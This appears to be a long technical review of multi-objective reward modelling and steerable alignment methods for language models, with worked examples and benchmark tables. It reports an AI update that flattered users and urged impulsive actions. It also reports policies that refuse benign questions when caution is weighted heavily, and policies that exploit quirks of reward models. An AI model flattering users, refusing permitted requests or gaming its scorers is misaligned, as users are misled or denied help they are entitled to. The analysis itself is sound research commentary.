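In both rows, the short answer scores 0.1 lower on accuracy and 0.4 higher on brevity than the longer one. If the weights sum to 1, a weighted sum ranks the short answer higher in both rows when the weight on accuracy is below 0.8, and lower in both when it is above 0.8. The minimum of the two scores ranks the short answer higher in one row and lower in the other, so no fixed weights can reproduce this ranking.

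Liu and colleagues describe rewards that can express a priority a weighted sum cannot, because an easy attribute earns nothing until a more important one has passed a threshold. If brevity counts only when accuracy is at least 0.8, the short answer to the drug question gets no credit for brevity, so the full answer scores higher. They found thresholds more dependable than large weights. When one objective is much easier than another, a model often improves on the easy one whatever the weights are, and models trained with thresholds did better on the more important objective than models trained with a heavier weight on it.

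Constrained training handles a minimum on the average instead. The developer asks for the greatest average brevity among policies whose average accuracy is at least 0.8. A common method uses the reward

brevity + λ × (accuracy − 0.8)

and adjusts λ, the price of accuracy, during training. While average accuracy is below 0.8, λ rises. When there is accuracy to spare, it falls, though never below zero. The developer sets the requirement and training finds the exchange rate, which reverses the usual order.

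Suppose a policy must average at least 0.8 in accuracy, and can give either a short answer with accuracy 0.6 and brevity 0.9 or a full one with accuracy 1.0 and brevity 0.3. The best policy that meets the requirement gives each answer half the time, for an average accuracy of 0.8 and an average brevity of 0.6. If the reward is brevity plus weighted accuracy, both answers get the same reward when the weight is 1.5. With a lower weight, the policy always gives the short answer and breaks the requirement. With a higher weight, it always gives the full answer and is longer than it needs to be. At exactly 1.5, the best mixture gets the same reward as always giving the short answer, so a fixed reward can't replace the constraint even with the correct weight.

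This solution also shows how much the wording of a requirement matters. Half of its answers have an accuracy of 0.6, which is acceptable to a developer who wants a good average but not to a user who said accuracy must never fall that low.

### Can one number represent any goal?

Chebyshev scores and thresholds still give each response a single number, so the faults described so far are specific to the weighted sum and don't apply to all scalar rewards. Whether a scalar reward can represent every goal is an older dispute. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward received over time.

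In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues made a claim that is bolder than Sutton's but easy to confuse with it. They suggested that intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, could arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. They discussed conflicting aims only briefly, writing that a scalar "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and that methods for several objectives are solutions to special cases.

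In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a scalar reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They raised the dent problem and pointed out that no scalar can represent a strict order of priorities, such as one in which even the smallest gain in accuracy outweighs any gain in brevity. They also argued that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost immediately when its goals change.

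The dent objection applies to weighted combinations, which Silver and colleagues mentioned, but not to Chebyshev scoring, which also produces a single number. The objection about strict priorities is correct for attributes that vary continuously, but it is weaker in practice because graders use coarse scales. If accuracy is either 0 or 1, a small enough weight on brevity gives accuracy strict priority.

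Formal work has since replaced much of this argument with conditions for when a reward can express a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, not on what came before. It proves that no such reward can express some tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. Similarly, suppose a two-word text may use either British or American spelling as long as it is consistent, and the reward scores each word separately. If both consistent texts earn the highest total, the two inconsistent texts must earn it too, because together they contain the same four words as the consistent pair. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. This limit matters less for chat models, because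 their reward models usually score the whole response and can take its consistency into account.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked which goals a scalar can represent. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, including gambles over those outcomes. They started from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that assigning each outcome a single number and averaging by probability can represent such preferences if and only if they meet four conditions.

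| Condition | What it requires | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can rank any two outcomes or call them equal | Two values the person regards as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | A preference that runs in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third outcome leaves their order unchanged | A minimum on the average |
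| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | A strict order of priorities |

Bowling and colleagues added a fifth condition, about how preferences carry over from one step to the next. A goal must meet this condition for its reward to depend only on the latest step. Only the four conditions in the table matter for a reward model that reads a finished response.

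The earlier policy with short and full answers shows how a minimum on average accuracy breaks independence. On its own, the short answer falls below the minimum, so the full answer is better. If each is mixed half and half with the full answer, the preference reverses, because the mixture containing short answers meets the minimum with an average accuracy of 0.8 and is briefer. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude only that such goals fall outside what the hypothesis covers, not that they are irrational.

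Other papers identify different goals as hard to express with a scalar reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a scalar excludes incomparable values from the start. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a fixed function can combine several drives into a scalar, but argues that minimum requirements are hard to express this way. That is true of minimum requirements on averages, but a threshold reward can enforce a minimum on each response.

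For a chat model, one number can represent most trade-offs that a single person might settle on, but that doesn't mean anyone can change the trade-off afterwards. Responses with different strengths can have the same total, as in the earlier rubric example, and *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, proves that ordinary GRPO then gives them identical training signals. A developer can't tell from the total alone which response suits a reader who now cares more about brevity, but can recompute the total with new weights if the separate scores were kept. This is the most useful part of Vamplew and colleagues' reply for user control, and it holds even if the reward hypothesis is true.

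Silver and Sutton, two defenders of scalar reward, have since moved in this direction. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict agents that learn mainly from their own experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), such an agent could add measures to its reward function and drop others as the user's goals change. The agent would still maximise one number at any moment, but it would need separate measures to calculate that number.

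### Preferences that run in circles

Even one careful person can have intransitive preferences. Suppose someone compares responses two at a time and picks the one that is better on at least two of three attributes.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a person comparing two responses chooses the one that is better on at least two of three attributes: accuracy, brevity and warmth. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and warmth, and C beats A on brevity and warmth. No scores can reproduce these choices, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* expresses this constraint as a requirement that the differences in score around any loop add up to zero. The best Bradley–Terry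 fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although the person's choices are completely predictable. A more detailed reward model may distinguish the three responses more clearly, but it can't reproduce the choices either, because it still has to give each response one number.

Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal involves a cycle of preferences. Counting attributes is a poor way to choose because it ignores the size of each difference, but it plausibly describes how people click. Casper and colleagues note that the standard method assumes a person's desires are consistent with some reward function. A group's preferences can also form a cycle, even when every member's preferences are consistent.

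A pairwise preference model replaces the single score with the probability that one response is preferred to another, so it can represent preferences that form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. This makes training a policy harder, because there is no score to maximize. Nash learning instead trains the policy so that no other policy's responses would be preferred to its own more than half the time. In this case, the policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each, as in rock, paper, scissors. The person therefore gets a random response and has no way to ask for a warmer one.

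### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a signal to a combined reward can make a model behave worse, as a ChatGPT update showed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

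OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their "relative weighting" shapes the model's behaviour. The update it examines added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

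Two changes to a reward can together outweigh its primary signal, even if neither does so alone and the signal's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest answer 0.3 ahead of a flattering one, and each change moves the total 0.2 towards flattery. The honest answer stays 0.1 ahead after either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 after both. These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish its weights or say how much each change contributed, so others cannot check its explanation.

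OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It later committed to treating sycophancy as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. This is a minimum requirement applied outside the weighted sum, so a gain in popularity can't make up for failing it.

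OpenAI said in its initial post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised features that would give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. A user of the April model who wanted blunt criticism could ask for it, but could not reduce the weight of the thumbs-up signal, because the model had already been trained on it.

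## Training one model to follow a set of weights

A developer who wants users to be able to change the weights after training could train a separate model for every setting and let each user pick one. With two attributes and weights in steps of 0.1, that means eleven models. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used about 102 hours on an A100 graphics processor to train eleven such models with 7 billion parameters each. Three attributes would require 66 models. The developer could instead train one model that receives the weights along with the prompt and responds accordingly. Training it requires a separate score for each attribute, which a record of preferred responses doesn't contain.

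### Scoring each attribute separately

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark errors in responses instead of only choosing between them. A small language model, T5-large, answered factual questions from supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and missing information. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs, and workers agreed more often about each kind of error than about which answer was better.

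The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of error. During reinforcement learning, the policy received a relevance reward after each part of a sentence, a factuality reward after each sentence and a completeness reward at the end, each multiplied by its weight. In both human and automatic evaluation, the resulting model made fewer errors of every kind than one trained on a single reward learned from comparisons. Changing the weights changed the model's behavior, but each new set required another training run, and the researchers chose the weights.

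Public datasets of attribute ratings followed. For *HelpSteer* (2023), raters in the United States scored English-language responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *ORBIT* (2026), which uses this dataset to test a newer control method, reports that the dataset contains 37,120 responses rated on a scale from 0 to 4.

Attributes with different names can measure nearly the same thing. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), correctness correlated at 0.94 with overall helpfulness, so a control that trades one for the other would have little effect. Verbosity correlated at only 0.06 with helpfulness, so length is a much better candidate for a separate control.

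*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model built from eight datasets that gives each response 19 attribute scores. It learns from the ratings themselves rather than from comparisons, which discard the size of each difference. Most of the attribute scores rose with length, so the researchers subtracted from each the multiple of the verbosity score that removed the correlation.

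ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size, 8 billion parameters, scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. To choose, ArmoRM still has to combine its 19 scores into one number. A small network sets the weights based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a risky request than in a mathematics problem. The network learns to set these weights from past comparisons, and the user cannot adjust them.

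### Making the weights an input

Once each attribute has its own score, the basic training loop is short:

1. Draw a prompt and a set of weights, such as 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for completeness.
2. Give both to the policy, either by writing the weights into the prompt or by using them to alter the policy's parameters.
3. Generate a response.
4. Score each attribute separately.
5. Combine the scores into a weighted sum.
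6. Adjust the policy to make responses with high totals more likely under those weights, then start again with new ones.

The policy learns to use the weights because it earns less reward when it ignores them. In the earlier example of short and complete answers, a policy that always gives the tight paragraph earns an average of 0.71 across the three settings in the table. A policy that gives the sentence, the paragraph or the full page according to the weights earns 0.79. If one answer were best on every attribute, both policies would earn the same, and training would not teach the policy to use the weights.

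Existing methods differ mainly in what they give the policy and how they update it.

| Method | What the policy receives | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | A value for each attribute | Imitates responses that have those values |
| Rewards-in-Context | A target reward score for each attribute | Imitates responses that have those scores |
| MODPO | No weights, since each setting has its own policy | From preference pairs |
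| Controllable Preference Optimization | A desired level of each attribute | From preference pairs |
| Panacea | Weights, built into its parameters | By raising the weighted sum |
| Conditional Language Policy | Weights, which blend several copies of its parameters | By raising the weighted sum |

The first two methods label existing responses with their scores and train the model to produce each response from the prompt and the labels. A user can then request a verbosity of 1 instead of 3. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, trained this way on *HelpSteer*, let users adjust verbosity and complexity. It also scored 7.54 on MT Bench, a test of chat quality, the best result at the time for a model trained on open data. Imitating labeled responses is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it doesn't search for better responses than those in the data. Someone must also translate a user's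 priorities into target scores, and high targets on two conflicting attributes may match few or no examples.

MODPO, short for multi-objective direct preference optimisation, extends DPO to several attributes. According to Lee and colleagues, it trains reward models for the other attributes once and reuses them for every set of weights, but it still needs a new policy for each set. MO-ODPO, a later, related method, puts the weights in the prompt. It generates two responses and marks the one with the higher weighted sum as preferred. DPO uses only this label and ignores the size of the difference. If the same response is preferred under every set of weights, the weights have no effect on training. When Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, changing the weights hardly changed the scores. Its developers had reported better control after training a larger model for longer.

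Panacea and Conditional Language Policy change the model's parameters instead of its prompt. Panacea builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and adds a small trainable correction to each layer. The correction is a sum of a few patterns, each multiplied by a strength. Panacea uses the weights as some of these strengths, so new weights immediately change every layer that has a correction.

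### Hypervolume

A method that accepts weights produces a set of results, one for each setting of the weights. Researchers usually compare these sets by hypervolume. With two attributes, they plot each result as a point and choose a reference point that is worse than all of them. They then draw a rectangle from the reference point to each result and measure the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. With three attributes, they measure a volume instead.

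With the reference point at zero for both shortness and completeness, the one-sentence, one-paragraph and full-page answers together cover an area of 0.63. The rambling half-page answer adds no area because its rectangle lies inside the paragraph's. Without the paragraph, the area falls to 0.47.

That is a loss of a quarter, but the percentage depends on the reference point. With the reference point at −1 on both attributes, the same change lowers the area from 3.48 to 3.32, or by 5%. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the scales and reference points match. A method tested at more settings also has more chances to add area.

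Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights produced which result. A model that gave a full page to users who wanted brevity and one sentence to users who wanted completeness would score as well as a model that did the opposite. Many researchers therefore add a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 1 means raising a weight always moved the results in the right direction, but the movement may be tiny.

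No users took part in the 2026 experiments below. Reward models, other language models or standard tests scored the responses. Where the weights varied, the researchers set them, usually at regular intervals.

### Weights as target levels

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which trains the policy to raise the weighted sum and also to bring its average attribute scores close to the weights themselves. It applies a penalty when the mean squared difference between scores and weights exceeds 0.1. At each step, the algorithm sets how much each aim counts to try to find an update that improves both.

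To compare scores with weights, MOC puts them on a common scale. It subtracts the running average from each score, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1. An average response therefore scores 1, and a weight of 0.2 becomes a target 1.6 standard deviations below average. MOC penalizes helpfulness that exceeds its target by more than the tolerance, even if the extra helpfulness doesn't reduce harmlessness. He et al. defend this by saying that control means matching what the user asked for, not getting the highest score. But a user who gives helpfulness a low weight may only want harmlessness to take priority when the two conflict.

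The main experiment used Llama 2 7B and prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. The researchers compared MOC with three alternatives, including Rewarded Soups, which merges models that were each trained on one attribute.

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 |
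| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.85 |
| A separate model for each setting | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 0.98 |

MOC covered the largest area, but the separate models followed the order of the weights just as well. They also had only five settings, while MOC had eleven. With enough training, a model trained for one set of weights should score at least as high on that weighted sum as a shared model. The large gap on humour and helpfulness is therefore probably due in part to how the researchers trained and tested the separate models.

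A test on Qwen2.5-7B removed each part of the method in turn. Control was much weaker without the penalty, when the model was trained only on the weighted sum with the weights in its prompt. Tau fell from 0.96 to 0.56 and hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. With only the penalty, tau was 0.02. Control was also harder with three attributes, where average tau was 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

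He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than reward models, and one of their examples shows why. A user asks how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggests approaching slowly or distracting the animal by throwing food, which the paper presents as practical advice.

### Which weights to train on

The first step of the training loop is to draw a set of weights. Most methods use a fixed rule for this, often a Dirichlet distribution, which generates weights that add up to one and can favour either balanced or extreme sets. Lee and colleagues compared three such rules. The one that favoured balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

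The MAESTRO method changes the distribution of weights during training. It generates eight responses under different weights, shifts the distribution towards the weights that earned low total scores, trains the policy on weights drawn from the new distribution, and repeats. The policy receives its weights in ordinary words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", with a description of each attribute.

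However, a low total doesn't always mean that the policy needs more training. In the example of short and complete answers, even a perfect policy gets its lowest total at equal weights, because no answer is excellent on both attributes. A rule that selects weights with low totals would keep selecting equal weights after the policy could no longer improve there.

MAESTRO still did well on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions about safety. With Llama 2 7B, it reached a hypervolume of 10.6 for harmlessness and helpfulness. The best competitor, Bone Soups, which merges models, reached 9.5, while Panacea reached 7.7 and Rewards-in-Context 6.6. MAESTRO's weighted score at its worst setting was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competitor at its own worst setting. Training MAESTRO took about nine hours of processor time, less than half as much as any alternative. On summaries of Reddit posts,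 MAESTRO essentially tied with Bone Soups, at 1.48 to 1.47, because the two attributes, quality and faithfulness to the post, hardly conflicted and left little trade-off to control.

Lee and colleagues also rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the results of Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that its policy had learned the quirks of particular scorers. In another test, they gave MAESTRO's policy a set of weights for two attributes it had not trained on. The range of its scores was four to five times as wide as that of the untrained base model given the same instructions. This suggests that the policy had learned something general about following percentages. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current chat model would follow the same words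 without special training.

The examples also show that an attribute may not mean what its name suggests. The "humour" scorer rewards short, casual replies over long explanations. When a user asks which animals people can hunt for fun, the policy lists several if helpfulness has all the weight, adds advice about local laws and licences if the weights are equal, and refuses to answer if harmlessness has all the weight. A cautious user who moves a slider all the way to "harmless" would lose that advice along with the rest of the answer.

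Xu and colleagues use a second network to choose the training weights based on each prompt. They tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They also tried deriving the weights from the scores of the policy's own responses, so that a response scoring high on humour would become an example of a high weight on humour. This did worse than drawing the weights at random. They also found that raising an attribute's weight in Rewards-in-Context sometimes lowered that attribute's score.

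### Tolerating losses during training

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on a weighted sum can stop at a poor compromise. Every small change from that point may help one attribute and hurt another by as much, even if a larger change would improve both. Its method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, therefore discounts a loss on one attribute when the others gain.

Suppose the next word in a response scores 1 point better than expected on helpfulness and 1.5 points worse on harmlessness. At equal weights, the total is −0.25, so ordinary training makes the word less likely. At the discount strength listed in the paper's settings, only 24% of the loss counts, so the total becomes +0.32 and training makes the word more likely. With two attributes, the discount applies whenever one gains and the other loses, which is when the weights are supposed to determine the outcome.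 Tan and colleagues prove that the discount fades as training settles, but the proof assumes that the gains and losses themselves shrink.

Researchers compared Pareto-Lenient Consensus with other methods by training Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated responses to 500 prompts from 0 to 10 on each attribute. Pareto-Lenient Consensus averaged 7.49, compared with 7.03 for a method that looks for updates that improve every attribute and 6.49 for Rewards-in-Context. A policy trained on only one of the two attributes scored 7.13, higher than every balancing method except Pareto-Lenient Consensus. On BeaverTails, Pareto-Lenient Consensus had a hypervolume about 32% larger than that of Rewards-in-Context.

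The algorithm fixes the weights for a whole training run and doesn't give them to the policy as input, so it appears to need a new run for each setting. It may find better compromises, but it doesn't let a user choose among them.

One of the paper's examples also casts doubt on the scores. A user asks whether to skip paying a ticket, and the response from the model trained with equal weights is yes, on the grounds that ticket costs are a common form of unfair taxation. Tan and colleagues describe this response as superior and balanced. They also note that the field has no accepted test of whether responses match a user's weights or merely exploit the reward models.

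### Prompts that leave room for both

The methods so far take the conflict between attributes as given. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that training prompts create part of this conflict. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, the safe response is usually a refusal, which scores badly on helpfulness. A model trained on many such prompts learns to be safe by being unhelpful.

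The researchers first checked whether generating more responses would solve the problem. On prompts from a safety dataset, over 30% of responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and this share hardly changed when they sampled 64 responses per prompt instead of 16. Models trained on the best and worst of these samples, along with samples for ordinary requests, were harmless more than 99% of the time, but their win rate for helpfulness stayed at 53% to 54%, compared with 50% for the starting model.

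The MORA method rewrites prompts for which the policy's responses score low on helpfulness. A language model combines each of these prompts with a different kind of request. For example, a question about making a toxic gas might become a question about which cleaning products a school must store apart. A good answer to the new question can be both safe and detailed. The policy then generates several responses to each rewritten prompt, and MORA keeps the prompts that produce both safe and unsafe responses. DPO trains the policy to prefer the most helpful safe response to the least helpful unsafe one.

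The researchers replaced the original safety data with 5,856 of these prompts and trained versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The table shows the results for Llama 3 trained on safety and helpfulness together.

| Method | Harmless responses | Win rate for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |

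MORA does better than each of the others on both measures. This moves the front outwards, so even users who disagree about caution could benefit. In a separate test, adding more of the rewritten prompts raised helpfulness to as much as 73% while harmlessness stayed above 97%. That test did not add the same number of ordinary prompts for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from the extra data.

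The evidence that MORA removes the conflict is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because Huang and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness on different prompts. The harmlessness test, AdvBench, consists of openly harmful requests, while the helpfulness test, AlpacaEval, consists mostly of ordinary ones. A model can do well on both by refusing the harmful requests and answering the ordinary ones. Neither test focuses on borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose, where users are most likely to want different amounts of caution. MORA also takes no weights as input, so the nurse and a worried parent would get the same balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

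## Mixing separately trained models

A developer can also train one specialist model for each attribute, such as a brief model and a thorough one, and mix them when a user sets the weights. Two attributes then require two training runs instead of eleven. Adding a third requires one more, whereas a single model that takes weights as input would need retraining. But nobody has trained the mixture itself, so its quality depends on how the developer combines the specialist models.

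### Averaging parameters

A model's parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Averaging computes each number in the mixed model from the matching numbers in the specialists:

mixed parameter = w₁ × parameter in specialist 1 + w₂ × parameter in specialist 2 + …

The mixing weights sum to one. If a parameter is 0.20 in the brief specialist and 0.10 in the thorough one, a user who puts a weight of 0.7 on brevity and 0.3 on thoroughness gets a model in which that parameter is 0.17. The result is one ordinary model that runs as fast as either specialist.

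It is surprising that averaging two models' parameters produces sensible text, because two networks can do the same computation with different parameters. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word counts. Attention multiplies the results of two sets of parameters, so reversing the sign of both sets doesn't change the output, just as 3 × 2 and −3 × −2 both make 6. But averaging the original with its reversed copy gives 0 × 0, so that part of the model stops working.

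Specialists mostly avoid this problem if they start as copies of the same trained model and stay close to it. Small changes to the parameters change the output roughly in proportion, so half of each specialist's change has about half of its effect. The method in *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) relies on this proportionality. Its working hypothesis is that the averaged model scores at least as high on every attribute as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. The paper proves that the hypothesis holds approximately in a simplified case and notes that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

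They tested the method on LLaMA-7B with pairs of reward models. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. As the averaging weight moved from 0 to 1, the scores formed a front above the straight line between the two specialists, similar in shape to the front from models retrained at each setting. The area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for retraining on news summaries, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on summaries of Reddit posts. In a test on image captions, averaging the specialists' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but doubled the computation needed for each answer.

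In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied averaging to preferences users might state in words. They trained six specialists from the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu, one for each preference in three opposing pairs: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Choosing one preference from each pair gives eight combinations. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers then compared the averaged specialists with other methods on 50 prompts.

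| Method | Average win rate, GPT-4 judging | Average win rate, people judging |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged specialists | 55% | 55% |
| One model trained on all eight combinations | 52% | 59% |
| Tulu with the wishes in its prompt | 52% | 45% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 44% | 47% |

GPT-4 and the human judges disagreed about the best method. The researchers also used the 50 test prompts to select a version of each trained model, giving the trained methods an advantage over prompting.

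Averaging made it easier to add new preferences. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations rose to sixteen. Averaging required training only two more specialists, while the single model had to be retrained on all sixteen combinations. With GPT-4 as judge, the averaged specialists beat the single model in 59% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

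### Multiplying next-word probabilities

Multi-objective decoding, a method from Shi and colleagues, keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions. At each step, every specialist assigns a probability to each possible next word. The method raises each probability to the power of that specialist's weight, multiplies the results for each word, and rescales the products so that they sum to one.

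Suppose the next word must be "yes" or "no". One specialist gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.3. At equal weights, the calculation is:

- "yes": 0.8^0.5 × 0.3^0.5 = 0.490
- "no": 0.2^0.5 × 0.7^0.5 = 0.374
- probability of "yes": 0.490 / (0.490 + 0.374) = 0.57

With a weight of 0.8 on the first specialist, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.72. At equal weights, a plain average would give 0.55, nearly the same as multiplying. The two rules differ more when one specialist gives a word almost no probability, because multiplying keeps the word rare while averaging can leave it common.

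Shi and colleagues derive the rule from the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, in which a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). Raising the specialists' probabilities to weights that sum to one and multiplying them gives, apart from a constant,

reference probability × exp((w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂) / β)

This is the policy that training on the weighted sum would have produced, but the developer gets it without another training run or access to the reward models. It also has the limits of a weighted sum, including difficulty reaching compromises that lie in a dent in the Pareto front.

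The derivation is exact for whole responses, but applying the rule one word at a time is an approximation. Suppose two specialists each give openings X and Y a 50% chance. After X, they give the same probabilities to every continuation. After Y, there are two possible endings, and each specialist gives a different one a 90% chance. At equal weights, the rule for whole responses gives X a probability of 62.5%, because it gives more weight to openings after which the specialists' probabilities match. The word-by-word rule leaves X at 50% because it doesn't account for what follows each opening.

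In tests on Llama 2 7B with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multiplying probabilities improved the overall reward by 12.8% compared with averaging parameters. Retraining for each setting still gave better trade-offs between harmlessness and humour.

Multiplication can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they share a vocabulary. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality.

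| Model or mixture | Coding score | Mathematics score | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| Mixture, about a third each | 22.0 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| Mixture, 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general | 45.1 | 44.0 | 0.6 |

The mixture with 75% weight on the coding model did better than that model alone on all three tests. But the equal mixture was worse at coding than any of the three models alone, so a mixture's performance doesn't always fall between those of its component models. The derivation doesn't strictly cover this case, because the coding model learned by imitating examples instead of from a reward.

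### Guiding a fixed model with small reward models

Training a full-size specialist for each attribute takes a lot of compute when the model is large. An approach that needs less compute leaves the large model unchanged and uses small reward models to adjust its probabilities as it generates text.

Ordinary reward models are poorly suited to this because they learn to score finished responses. Their scores for unfinished text are unreliable, and writing out a continuation for every candidate word is slow. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead use a reward model that is itself a language model. Its score for a response is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each word. They train it on ordinary comparisons, so that the preferred response gets the higher total. The score therefore splits into one part per word, and the rule for the next word becomes

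base model's probability × (reward model 1's probability)^(w₁/β) × (reward model 2's probability)^(w₂/β) × …

again rescaled to sum to one. Unlike in multi-objective decoding, the base model always counts in full, and β sets how strongly the reward models can change its choices.

GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens (word fragments) with a base model and one reward model of 7 billion parameters each. A method that wrote out short continuations for ten candidate tokens took 131 seconds. With GPT-4 as judge, GenARM's responses beat those of a model trained with DPO on the same data in 48% of comparisons and lost in 45%. Using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter model closed more than 70% of the gap in win rate between the unguided large model and a version trained with DPO.

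Xu and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The resulting front was better than that of Rewarded Soups and about as good as that of retrained models. To trace it, they varied the exponent on helpfulness from 0 to 1 but the exponent on harmlessness from 5 to 0, so the settings again had no common unit.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PARM* that separately trained reward models can give conflicting guidance. They trained a single reward model that takes the attribute weights as input and compared it with the other methods on Alpaca-7B, using prompts that test safety. The last column shows the weighted sum of attribute scores, averaged over eleven settings of the weights.

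| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |

GenARM had the second-largest hypervolume but the lowest weighted score. It could produce good trade-offs, but often not the one that matched the weights. The scale of the weights may partly explain this, because Lin and colleagues used weights that sum to one, while Xu and colleagues had let harmlessness count up to five times as much.

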